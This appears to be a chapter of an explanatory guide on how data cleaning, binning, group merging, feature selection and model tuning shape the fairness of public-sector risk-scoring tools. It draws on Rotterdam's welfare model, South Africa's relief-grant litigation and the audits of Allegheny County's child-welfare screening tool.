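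Deleting incomplete records removes more of the disadvantaged group, but it may not make a model less fair than filling in the missing values would. In *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) removed values from three standard datasets, on credit, criminal justice and income, to imitate each of the three situations. They compared deletion with three simple ways of filling in missing values: the most common value, a regression estimate, and the value found among the most similar records. They measured fairness as the gap between a privileged and an unprivileged group in how often the model gave them the favourable outcome, both overall and separately among people who did and did not merit it. Deletion produced the smallest gaps on average, and the reason values were missing had no significant effect.

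The finding counts against a rule that builders should never delete incomplete data, but it doesn't make deletion safe. A model can treat two groups more equally by predicting less accurately for both. An earlier study by Fernando and colleagues, which Bhatti and colleagues review, found that deletion gave more fairness but less accuracy than filling gaps. The best method also often depended on the learning algorithm. Another study in the review, by Caton and colleagues, found the same dependence, so a builder can't settle the method before choosing the model.

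A more elaborate method, multiple imputation by chained equations, usually did best in a comparison of six methods on 69 datasets described in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025). It estimates each incomplete field from the others, and repeats this to produce several completed datasets, so that the spread of the estimates reflects the uncertainty. But the comparison measured how well the methods served later predictions, not how they treated groups. Bhatti and colleagues left such methods out because, they say, nobody has yet worked out how to combine fairness measurements from those datasets.

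Many builders leave this work to software that automatically finds and repairs suspicious records. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested such software in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, with more than 26,000 model evaluations on five datasets. In most cases, cleaning had no significant effect on accuracy or fairness. When it did affect fairness, it was more likely to make it worse than better. They also found that poor data quality in general was not tied to group membership, but some specific problems were. For example, missing values were more common among historically disadvantaged groups, so they probably deserve a builder's attention first.

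In Rotterdam, even a missing caseworker comment could affect a person's score. The model's 315 inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as remarks on a person's appearance. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments about people with weak Dutch in fields such as "attitude". When Lighthouse Reports built a test profile of a young migrant man, the absence of such comments raised his score slightly. A caseworker may have left a field blank because the conversation was difficult or the appointment short, but the blank still counted against the recipient.

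### Putting numbers into bands

Builders often replace an exact number with a band, such as "under 30" for age. Bands are easy to explain, reduce the effect of small errors in the records, and reveal less about each person. But they also give everyone in a band the same risk. Suppose the office has 50 applicants aged 18 to 20, of whom 15 make a mistake (30%), and 150 aged 21 to 29, of whom 15 do (10%). The "under 30" band has a rate of 30 in 200, or 15%, which is half the rate of the younger group and one and a half times that of the older group.

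Keeping the exact number avoids this, although some models then split it into bands anyway. Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions that split people at exact values. Where bands are necessary, the builder can take the edges from a legal rule, such as an age at which entitlement changes, or place them so that each band holds the same number of people. An official can explain an edge based on a legal rule to an applicant. Bands of equal size make the statistics steadier, but may put an edge at age 33 without a defensible reason. To find a bad edge, a builder can move it by a year and count how many people gain or lose a flag.

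Bands matter again when someone tests a model for bias, because they define the groups in the test. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) found that nine articles had prepared a popular dataset of a Portuguese bank's telephone sales calls in seven different ways, and had split age into two groups in three different ways. One of these splits compared people aged 25 to 59 with everyone younger or older. In a model like Rotterdam's, where scores fall steadily with age, that split would average the high scores of the young with the low scores of the old and hide much of the pattern.

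Simson and colleagues then trained 13 models under each of the seven preparations and ranked them. The accuracy rankings largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of 0.04. One model came second for fairness under one preparation and second from last under another. The preparations also differed in the version of the dataset and in whether the test compared people by age, job or marital status, so the bands alone didn't cause all of this. A model that is fair between age groups may not be fair between married and single people. Still, an agency that reports its model as "the fairest of those tested" tells readers very little unless it also explains how it drew the groups.

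### Merging and dropping groups

Categories raise the same problem more acutely, because a builder can hide a group's error rate by merging it with another group. The office had set a limit that the tool may wrongly flag at most 5% of applicants in any group. If the tool wrongly flags 12 of the 100 applicants from a language minority, it exceeds that limit. But if the builder merges them into "other languages" with 300 people, of whom the tool wrongly flags 6, the combined rate is 18 out of 400, or 4.5%, and the tool passes.

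Merging small groups can be justified because their error rates are unreliable and their members may be identifiable. In a group of 10 people, one wrong flag gives a rate of 10%, but the statistical uncertainty runs from under 1% to about 45%, so the figure is almost meaningless. A builder can instead keep the group in the data, publish its figures with the uncertainty, and collect several months of records before judging. An "Other" category usually combines people who share only the fact that their groups are small. If merging is unavoidable, it should combine people whom the pipeline is likely to treat alike, such as speakers of languages for which the office has no interpreter.

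Fairness researchers have been surprisingly careless with racial categories. Simson and colleagues reviewed 280 experiments in 142 publications and looked closely at those that used the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled from the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The data sort defendants into six racial categories. Of the 59 studies that gave enough information to tell, 38 dropped some of the groups, 20 merged them, and one kept all six. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained. Only the study that kept all six had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants.

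Many fairness methods compare exactly two groups. A paper that only demonstrates such a method can fairly leave some groups out, since doing so harms no defendant. But builders copy published practice, and a method tested only on two groups may not work on six. Simson and colleagues did not interview builders in industry, so how often working tools leave out groups in this way remains unknown. Their main sample ends in 2021, though a check on papers from 2023 found largely the same habits.

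Poor documentation made such choices hard to catch. In half of 262 prediction experiments, readers couldn't tell which features the model used or had to guess. Ten of 22 publications on a German credit dataset reported extracting people's sex from a column that doesn't contain it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that researchers likewise took the COMPAS files as they were, apparently without checking how ProPublica had processed them.

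A public agency can also lose track of what its own categories mean. Rotterdam's records had numerical codes for 265 languages, and many recipients had the code "0". The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that it didn't know what the code meant. People with a "0" were over-represented among those the model flagged. The city could have prevented this with a rule that no category enters the model until someone can say in a sentence who is in it.

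### South Africa's relief grant: what counts as income

Such choices can decide cases even when no statistical model is used. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020 during the pandemic, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to working-age adults with little or no income. The South African Social Security Agency checks applications by computer against fixed rules, so the decision depends almost entirely on how those rules define income and where the agency looks for it.

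Under the regulations, an applicant has "insufficient means" if they receive no "income or financial support", with a threshold of R624 a month. The regulations did not define "income" or "financial support". The agency asked the banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month and treated all of it as income. As the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a deposit might be a temporary loan or money that the applicant was receiving for someone else. For example, if a woman earns R400 from cleaning and her sister gives her R300 to buy shoes for a nephew, the bank check counts R700 and the agency turns her down.

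The agency also searched government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register. Officials didn't update these regularly, so people stayed on a list long after they had lost the job or left the course that put them there. Rotterdam had a similar coverage problem, but here an outdated record could lead directly to a rejection. A 2021 research report, which the grant's challengers cited in court, estimated that the system might be refusing 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That figure is rough because it was inferred from the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs. Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred them from submitting new evidence, so the woman with the R300 deposit could not have explained what it was for.

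The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations in the High Court in Pretoria. The National Treasury replied that a programme on this scale needs protection against fraud, that bank data were the most reliable proof of means available, and that leaving out loans and gifts could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. In January 2025 the court agreed that safeguards were necessary but ruled against the government on most points (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*).

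The judge held that "income" means money received regularly from formal or informal work, business or investments. "Financial support" means other money that a person receives regularly, benefits from and has a legal right to. Under these definitions, the woman's income is R400, assuming her cleaning work is regular, so she falls below the threshold. Twala declared the database and bank checks unconstitutional, along with the ban on new evidence, the online-only application, and the levels of the threshold and the grant. The judge also concluded that the government was keeping checks it knew to be inaccurate in order to hold down the number of recipients. The agency may still ask about gifts and donations on the application form, as long as it doesn't count them as income.

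The Institute for Economic Justice told GroundUp, in *Can the SRD grant court order be implemented?*, that the agency could instead check income as it does for other grants, by accepting a sworn statement and asking for documents, such as three months of bank statements, where it needs them. This would refuse fewer eligible people and probably pay more ineligible ones. The government's system makes the opposite trade-off, and its errors harm people who by definition have almost nothing.

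Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The challengers told the court that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of applicants and that 99% of internal appeals failed, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reported from the hearing that the Treasury now put the cost of expanding the grant as ordered at up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges questioned whether online applications shut out people without phones or internet access. The court had still not ruled on 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. Its plan for a permanent replacement is on hold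 until the judgment.

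## Choosing which facts about people the model may use

After cleaning the records, the builder must decide which of the many columns may affect someone's score. Allegheny County's builders started with about 800. For Version 1, they ran a regression and chose features by their t-statistics (a feature's weight divided by the uncertainty in that weight), using a threshold they called "rather arbitrary". This kind of rule selects features only by how well they predict, so it makes no distinction between a parent's psychiatric diagnosis and an earlier finding of neglect.

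### Five checks on a feature

Suppose the builder at the invented benefits office proposes the feature "has ever used the city's debt advice service". Of the 1,000 applicants, 120 have used it, including 60 migrants. The builder can run five checks on the feature.

| Question | How to check | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it improve prediction? | Fit the model with and without it, and compare the results on applications kept aside for testing | The 150 flags catch 60 mistakes with it and 59 without it |
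| Whom does it mark? | Count the people who have it, group by group | 30% of migrants and 7.5% of other applicants |
| Can the person change it? | Ask what an applicant could do to make it stop counting | Nothing, because "ever" has no end date |
| Does the office hold it only for users of public services? | Ask how someone who paid for the same help would appear | Someone with a private adviser has no record |
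| Is it a proxy? | Try to guess people's group from it, and ask why it should predict mistakes at all | Half the people it marks are migrants, who are a fifth of applicants |

With the feature, the office catches one more mistake a month. The drawback is easy to miss because the number of flags stays at 150. Suppose that before the builder added the feature, 24 of the flagged applicants had used debt advice, and that afterwards 40 had. The office now checks 16 more people who once asked for help with their debts, and 16 fewer other applicants, to catch that one mistake.

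Builders must choose features using only the training records, but they often get this wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues report this as the second error in the original test of Version 1. Its 71 features were chosen using all the records, including those set aside for testing, which made the model look better than it was. Overlapping features cause another problem. If mostly the same applicants have used debt advice and had a repayment plan, dropping either feature changes almost nothing, so both look expendable, but dropping both might cause ten more mistakes. The builder should therefore try removing related features together as well as one at a time.

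A time window would let people escape the debt feature. But when people can change a feature, they may do so in ways that hurt them. Once applicants with debts hear that getting debt advice leads to a check, they may avoid seeking it. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, opposes giving parents their scores partly because she fears this would discourage them from seeking services. That fear seems at least as good a reason to leave records of those services out of the model.

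No formula combines the answers to the five checks. "Overpayments in the last five years" may also flag some groups more often than others, and an applicant can only wait for an overpayment to drop out of the five-year period, but the feature concerns what the office is checking. The debt feature does badly on four checks and gains little on the fifth, so the office should probably drop it. Whether or not it does, the office should record the figures and its reason, because an applicant may ask for them later.

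### Why deleting a sensitive attribute does not remove its influence

A model can recover much of the information in a deleted sensitive column, such as nationality or race, from the columns that remain. Agencies that worry about discrimination often delete the sensitive column and assume that this is enough.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 migrants make a mistake (20%), as do 60 of the other 800 applicants (7.5%). The builder deletes migrant status but keeps "asked for an interpreter", which is true of 150 migrants and 40 others. Once we know whether someone is a migrant, knowing whether they asked for an interpreter doesn't help predict mistakes. The rate is 20% for migrants and 7.5% for everyone else, whether or not they asked for one.

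| | Migrants | Others | Mistakes | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for an interpreter | 150 | 40 | 30 + 3 = 33 | 33 / 190 = 17.4% |
| Did not ask | 50 | 760 | 10 + 57 = 67 | 67 / 810 = 8.3% |

If the model had both the migrant status and interpreter columns, it would give the interpreter column no weight. Without migrant status, it estimates that people who asked for an interpreter are twice as likely to make a mistake. Three quarters of migrants get the higher estimate, compared with one in twenty non-migrants. Deleting migrant status also makes the 40 non-migrants who asked for an interpreter appear more than twice as risky as they are.

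The builder can find such a proxy by fitting a second model to predict the deleted attribute from the remaining features. Here, predicting "migrant" for everyone who asked for an interpreter would be right 150 times out of 190. The test requires data on people's migrant status, so the office should keep that attribute for testing even if it bars its use in scoring.

The simplest remedy is to drop the interpreter column as well. Everyone then scores 10%, and this tiny model predicts nothing. In a fuller model, the builder might want to keep whatever a feature predicts within each group. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to do this in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The builder includes the sensitive attribute when fitting the model, so that other features don't pick up its effect, and then uses its average value for everyone when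 calculating scores. A lawyer may object to using the attribute even for fitting. The method also doesn't help if migrants' higher rate comes from uneven checking in the past, which some groups in Rotterdam may have experienced.

Allegheny County considered using race in its family screening tool and decided against it, according to the Associated Press. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who built the tool, also state that race is not a predictor. HRDAG, one of the tool's auditors, lists race among the factors in a short web account, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, but the builders' statement is more specific and probably right. Critics told the Associated Press that data from government programmes can still stand in for race.

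### What the auditors found in Allegheny's features

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) carried out the 2023 audit with the ACLU. The county gave them the weights of several versions of the model, along with records of referrals from 2010 to 2014 that had about 800 variables and no names. They focused on the updated Version 2 that was in use in July 2021.

To find out what a set of features contributed, the auditors removed it from the candidates and refitted the model using the builders' own procedure, including its rule for discarding weak features. They trained each model on roughly 70% of the investigated cases and measured its AUC on the rest. The AUC was 0.739 with all the features and 0.737 without the juvenile-probation data. This means that in 1,000 pairs of children, one later removed from home and one not, the model without the probation data would give the removed child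 the higher risk score in about two fewer pairs.

Several of the features record whether anyone in the household has "ever" been in a public system. Removing these "ever-in" features also gave an AUC of 0.737. Removing the ever-in, juvenile-probation and behavioural-health features together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. The features apply to Black households far more often than to others.

| Someone in the household has ever been | Black households | Other households |
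|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for at least one of several public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The jail feature applies whatever the charge, even without a conviction, and nothing a parent does afterwards can remove it. The benefits features could hardly have helped distinguish between Black families, since they applied to nearly all of them. The version the auditors studied no longer used some of the benefits data. They report that the builders dropped it because its format had changed, and nobody seems to have decided that it was unfair.

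Three features came from the county's behavioural-health records: whether the child had any history there, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how long ago a parent had last used the services. The auditors looked for people who were identical on every feature except the alleged perpetrator's history. Those with the history scored between 0 and 3 points higher on the 20-point scale. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, which may trigger the default to investigate.

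The auditors conclude that the county can't use accuracy to decide whether to include such features, because models with and without them predict about equally well (researchers call this model multiplicity). That seems right, so the county needs some other reason to count a parent's treatment against the family.

Accuracy barely falls because other features carry much of the same information, as the interpreter column did, but this also limits what removal can achieve. Among referrals with at least five people on record, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Removing the ever-in features narrowed the gap to 15.6 points, a reduction of about a tenth. Removal helped the directly marked families more. Without the juvenile-probation data, the share of marked families with the "high-risk" label fell by over 10%.

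### The case for using more data

The builders' argument starts with what screeners did before the tool existed. Hotline staff could already open these records, and the county expected them to, but reading the history of everyone named in a call could take hours. Chouldechova and colleagues describe how screeners might let a father's recent trouble with the law decide one case but ignore the same fact in a similar one. A model at least gives the same fact the same weight every time. If the builders took jail records out of the model, screeners could still see them and weigh them however they liked.

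A longer history can also show a pattern that isn't visible in a single call. When the county reviewed cases that ended in a critical incident, it found many in which staff had dismissed several calls in a row. Each dismissal was defensible by itself, but the whole file suggested that someone should have visited.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that many of their features may only be proxies for the real causes of harm, and that the model could count as a formal version of "statistical discrimination", the practice of judging people by easily observed traits. They argue that avoiding this would require using only features that provably cause the outcome, which would make the model less accurate and decisions worse. Allegheny County's outside ethicists argued that not using the tool would raise significant ethical issues because it was more accurate than existing decisions, and the county's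 Department of Human Services agreed in *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017). According to Fortune (2023), the county said that disability data "is predictive of the outcomes".

These arguments support using a model more strongly than they support keeping every feature in it. If the model gets only two more pairs in a thousand wrong without a feature, the duty to be accurate hardly requires keeping it. The county's own evidence supports the same conclusion. In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a California study of a statistical model that researchers built entirely from child-protection records, without jail or health data. The study compared the model with the checklist that social workers there fill in by hand. Of the 7% of children whom the model ranked highest, 74.9% later entered foster care, against 50.3% of an equally large group ranked highest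 by the checklist.

The county could also collect more records on people who pay for private services. Dalton told the Associated Press that the county was considering private insurance data, which would cover more middle-class and wealthy families. Adding this data would make the records cover families of different incomes more evenly, but the scoring would also use more people's medical histories.

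The ACLU sent the county its findings in January and February 2023 and asked for comment. In *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, the ACLU says that neither the county nor the builders ever responded, and the county doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point reply since. The county could fairly reply that AUC covers the whole range of scores, while screeners act mainly on the highest ones. A model could lose very little AUC and still drop from the high-risk group some children who were later removed from their homes. The auditors' AUC figures can't rule this out, but the county has the data to check it. The county generally defends the tool by saying that staff can override the score, and that people should judge the tool by what happened to families after the county introduced it.

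### Whether the tool narrowed racial gaps in practice

Researchers have reached opposite-sounding answers to this question, largely because they compared different things.

A Carnegie Mellon University team found that from August 2016 to May 2018, the tool gave 32.5% of reported Black children a score that called for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children. The Associated Press, which published the figures, also reported the team's finding that screeners disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. The racial gap in actual investigations was smaller than the gap in the recommendations, hence the title of the team's summary, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Dalton called the comparison a "hypothetical scenario" because the county has never let the tool decide alone, but it still shows that the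 scores would widen the racial gap if followed alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared actual decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 that the county could either investigate or dismiss. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) evaluated a later period for the county in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. They compared about 31,000 records of children in such reports from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021, when Version 2 and its successor were in use. They reported the result with and without adjusting for differences between the children, including their risk scores.

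| Study | Comparison | Black–white gap in investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | All reports, before the tool and up to 2019 | Fell from 10.9 to 7.6 points |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Similar children with similar scores, before the tool and in 2019–21 | Fell from 5.0 to 3.4 points |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | All children, before the tool and in 2019–21 | Rose from 6.7 to 13.5 points |

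The last two rows come from the same data, and a small example shows how both can be true. Suppose 40 of 100 Black families and 20 of 100 white families have high scores. Before the tool, screeners investigate 55% of Black families and 50% of white families, whatever their score. Afterwards, they investigate 80% of high-scoring families and 40% of the rest, whatever their race. Families with the same score now get the same treatment, so the adjusted gap is zero. But screeners now investigate 56 Black families and 48 white families, so the overall gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 8.

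Something similar probably happened in Allegheny. Screeners used to investigate 51% of the children whom the later model placed in its top category, and in 2019–21 they investigated 82% of the children in that category. In the lowest category, the share fell from 31% to 19%. Decisions came to depend much more on the score, and the adjusted figure holds the score constant. The adjustment therefore removes the part of the gap that comes from using a feature such as a sibling's juvenile probation. People who think this feature is a fair reason for a higher score will prefer the adjusted figure, but people who think it unfair can't accept that figure as evidence of fairness.

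Rittenhouse and colleagues partly avoid this problem. Besides the overall gap, they estimated the gap between Black and white children who were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if left at home. It fell from about 9–10 points to about 6–7. This measure doesn't rely on the tool's score, but it assumes that courts remove children of both races for equally good reasons.

Most of the improvement came from reports with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6.0 points out of 9.2, or 65% (the 2023 draft put it at 83%). Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly rebounded, which fits the wider gap that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found later. The estimated 1.7-point reduction in the removal gap is less certain. It is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this large up to one time in ten.

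Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince are careful about what caused the changes they found. Their two periods are three years apart, the county changed its policies in between, and the pandemic began less than five months into the 17-month second period. After their adjustments, removals within 180 days fell by 33% among the reports that screeners had chosen to investigate. They also fell by 33% among abuse reports, where the score plays no part, so the overall decline is poor evidence that the tool reduced removals.

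A gap can also narrow without helping anyone. After the county's first evaluation in 2019, the advocacy group NCCPR (2019) complained that case disparities had shrunk because the county was opening cases on more white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results suggest that the tool did lead to more high-risk white children being investigated. The researchers point out that screeners also made fewer errors. The share of reports that staff dismissed but that ended in a removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, and the share investigated without a removal fell by 4% for both. In the highest-risk group, though, investigations without a removal became more common. Whether those families were better off depends on what happened as a result of the investigation.

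The best-designed study, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), is a field experiment in Colorado that randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see the score from a related tool. According to the Allegheny review, which cites a 2022 version, access to the score halved the racial gap in investigations and cut the gap in hospital stays for injuries by 56%. However, Black children made up only 4% of those in the Colorado system, and the tool set no default, so the result may not carry over to Allegheny. The experiment is also part of a research programme led by the Allegheny tool's builders.

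Together, the studies provide moderate evidence that screeners with the tool treat Black and white families with similar scores more alike than before, but they don't show that the features used to compute those scores are fair.

### Which features people accept

Surveys can help an agency decide which features to allow. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did much of the early work on such surveys. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), they asked online respondents whether using a feature was fair, then whether it would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate, or if it made the results more unequal between groups. An agency that asks only the first question will not identify people whose answers depend on the consequences.

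In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača and other colleagues asked 576 people about a tool that helps judges decide on bail. Respondents widely accepted the current charges and the defendant's own criminal record. They were much more doubtful about education, social life and the criminal records of family and friends. The team also asked them to rate each feature on eight properties:

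- whether it is reliable
- whether it is relevant
- whether it is private
- whether the person chose it
- whether it causes the outcome
- whether using it could start a vicious circle
- whether it makes results more unequal between groups
- whether it results from belonging to a sensitive group

The team could use a person's ratings of a feature to predict, with over 85% accuracy, whether that person would call it fair. Respondents often disagreed about a feature, but seemed to reason in similar ways from different views of the facts. For example, two people may both think it wrong to punish someone for what they didn't choose, but disagree about whether a defendant chose to be unemployed. Evidence might settle some disagreements like this.

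*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) found divisions that are harder to settle. People's views on features for bail decisions varied with their politics and their experience of the bail system. An agency that surveys only the general public will therefore hear too little from people who have been through an investigation.

Julian Nyarko, Sharad Goel and Roseanna Sommers tested how firm such opinions are in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2021). Most people disliked using race or gender to predict whether a defendant would be dangerous if released before trial. Support rose substantially among those who first read a short passage explaining that ignoring race or gender could put more Black or female defendants in jail. Computer scientists and lawyers changed their answers about as much as the public did. Apparently,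 many people want a sensitive attribute left out because they expect this to protect the group concerned.

That finding affects how to read opinion in Allegheny. The county's review describes seven discussion groups on predictive tools in child welfare, with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others. One view in the groups was that no model should use demographic facts or postcodes. The county replied that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of narrowing racial gaps, and that their concerns did not appear justified. The first point is reasonable, but nobody had shown them the 27% and 9% figures either, or told them that the model predicts almost as well without juvenile probation. A useful survey would give people both sets of figures for each feature and then ask whether the county should use that feature.

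## Tuning the model: objectives, penalties and weights

A feature included in the model may have a large effect on people's scores or none, depending on how the builder tunes the model. In tuning, the builder decides what the model should be good at, how strongly to penalise complexity, and how much each past record should count. Builders usually automate the search for good settings. In Allegheny County, the tool's builders also tuned it. Their report on Version 2 lists the settings in a technical appendix, which few of the parents concerned are likely to read.

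### Choosing what to optimise

Many builders tune for AUC, even though an office acts only on the top of the ranking. Suppose the benefits office compares two models. Model A has an AUC of 0.76 and finds 58 mistakes in its top 150 applications, while model B has an AUC of 0.75 and finds 62. This can happen if model A is better at ordering the applications further down, which nobody will check. A builder who tunes for AUC keeps model A, and the office misses four mistakes a month that it could have found. If the builder tuned for money recovered instead, one overpayment of €900 would count as much as nine of €100, so the model would probably give higher scores to large families, who receive larger payments.

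Vaithianathan and colleagues tuned the LASSO for Version 2 to maximise AUC and compared it with a random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. A plain logistic regression did much worse than all three.

| | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Share of reports flagged as high-risk | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Of reports that led to a removal, share flagged | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
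| Black children: risk of removal if flagged, compared with not flagged | 3.1 times | 2.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Other children: the same comparison | 3.2 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |

The AUCs are practically equal, but the choice of model would have affected which families were flagged. XGBoost would have caught more of the removals, partly by flagging more reports. A flag from the LASSO was about as informative for Black children as for others, but a flag from XGBoost was less informative for Black children. The builders chose the LASSO, but a county most concerned about missed cases could have used the same table to justify XGBoost.

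Builders must also decide how to handle rare outcomes. Since 900 of the office's 1,000 applications are correct, a model that predicts "correct" for everyone is right 90% of the time. Builders often respond with a class weight, which makes each rare case count more during fitting. In Allegheny's XGBoost model, each removal counted 4.43 times. If the benefits office counts each mistake nine times, the two classes carry equal total weight, but the scores are no longer probabilities. An application with a 10% risk gets a score of 50%, and one with a 25% risk gets 75%. The order stays much the same, so this makes little difference if the office only uses the scores to choose the top 150 applications to check, but it could seriously mislead an official who sees "75%" beside an application that is probably correct.

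### How a penalty selects the facts that count

The LASSO is a regression with an extra cost for using features. In a simplified version of the formula in the manual for glmnet, a software package for fitting such models, the procedure looks for the weights b that make this sum as small as possible:

average prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|)

The prediction error is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The vertical bars mean that weights of −0.5 and 0.5 add the same amount to the penalty. The hyperparameter λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. A feature's weight stays at exactly zero, and the feature drops out, unless moving the weight away from zero reduces the error faster than it adds to the penalty. If the first small step reduces the error at a rate of 0.016, the feature stays in the model when λ is 0.01, though with a smaller weight, and drops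 out when λ is 0.03.

Builders usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the training records into, say, ten parts. For each value of λ, they fit the model on nine parts and measure its AUC on the tenth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. The average of the ten AUCs estimates how well the model predicts. Their standard deviation divided by the square root of ten is the standard error, which indicates how far chance may have moved the average.

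Suppose a county building a new hotline tool tries three penalties and finds a standard error of 0.005.

| Penalty λ | Average AUC | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.741 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0.739 | 40 |
| 0.03 | 0.737 | 22 |

The smallest penalty gives the best AUC, but under the one-standard-error rule the builder takes the largest penalty whose AUC is within one standard error of the best. Any AUC of at least 0.736 qualifies, so the builder picks a penalty of 0.03, and the model uses 22 facts about a family instead of 60. A parent's stay in jail four years ago may be among the facts kept or the 38 dropped. A statistical convention determines whether it affects the family's chance of an investigation, without anyone at the county having had to give a reason.

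The ACLU's auditors report that Allegheny's builders used this rule. Vaithianathan and colleagues list the 126 variables that remained out of 451 candidates, including whether the report came in during the morning, whether the mother was married, and whether she had smoked before the pregnancy. The builders had dropped public benefit records, but the model still used a similar fact from the birth records: whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had paid for the birth.

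When chance could explain the difference between two models, there are good reasons to choose the simpler one, as the rule does. It is easier to check and explain, and many affected people would prefer an agency to use fewer facts about them. But the rule takes no account of which facts the model uses. It also depends on how much data the agency has. With four times as many records, the standard error would fall to about 0.0025. If the AUCs stayed the same, the builder would then pick 0.01, and 18 more facts would count for or against families because the county had more records.

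The standard error itself can be very inaccurate. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule on simulated data and found that the estimate could be 40% too high or too low, even with ten parts. If the county's 0.005 were 40% too high, the true figure would be about 0.0036, and again the builder should have picked 0.01. In the simulations, the rule was usually better than plain cross-validation at finding the features that truly mattered, but its predictions were often worse. Those tests used ordinary regression errors rather than AUC, so the exact percentages may not apply to a hotline tool.

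When features overlap, the LASSO penalty also tends to keep one and discard the others. "Parent in jail in the last year" might replace "parent ever in jail" because of a few cases in the training records, although the choice would matter very much to a parent released ten years ago. Rare facts are also at a disadvantage because glmnet puts all features on a common scale by default. Considered separately on that scale, a fact that is true of one family in 100 and raises the risk by 20 percentage points drops out before a fact that is true of half of all families and raises it by 5. A family in unusual circumstances may therefore get a score based mostly on what it has in common with others.

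A builder can bring reasons back into feature selection. In glmnet, each feature can have its own penalty factor, which multiplies λ. A county that wanted to use mental-health records only if they were very informative could give them a factor of three, and a factor of zero would exempt a feature from the penalty. The builder can also repeat the with-and-without check on each feature the LASSO chose, refitting the model without it to see whether prediction gets significantly worse. *Post model-fitting exploration via a “Next-Door” analysis* (2018) gives a procedure for this.

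### Making some people's records count for more

Builders can also weight the training records by group, to stop the model from learning that one group is riskier than another. Kamiran and Calders set out the usual method in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012). Each record keeps its features and its label, but gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

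The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has them. Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 past checks, and "positive" means the checker found a mistake. Of the 400 checks on people in group A, 240 are positive (60%). Of the 600 on people in group B, 240 are positive (40%). Overall, 480 of the 1,000 are positive (48%).

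| | Records | Calculation | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 240 | 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.24 | 0.80 | 192 |
| A, negative | 160 | 0.40 × 0.52 / 0.16 | 1.30 | 208 |
| B, positive | 240 | 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.24 | 1.20 | 288 |
| B, negative | 360 | 0.60 × 0.52 / 0.36 | 0.87 | 312 |

After weighting, 192 of 400 in group A and 288 of 600 in group B are positive, which is 48% in both. Group membership alone no longer helps a model fitted to these records predict the outcome. Scores can still differ between the groups because other features may be more common in one group.

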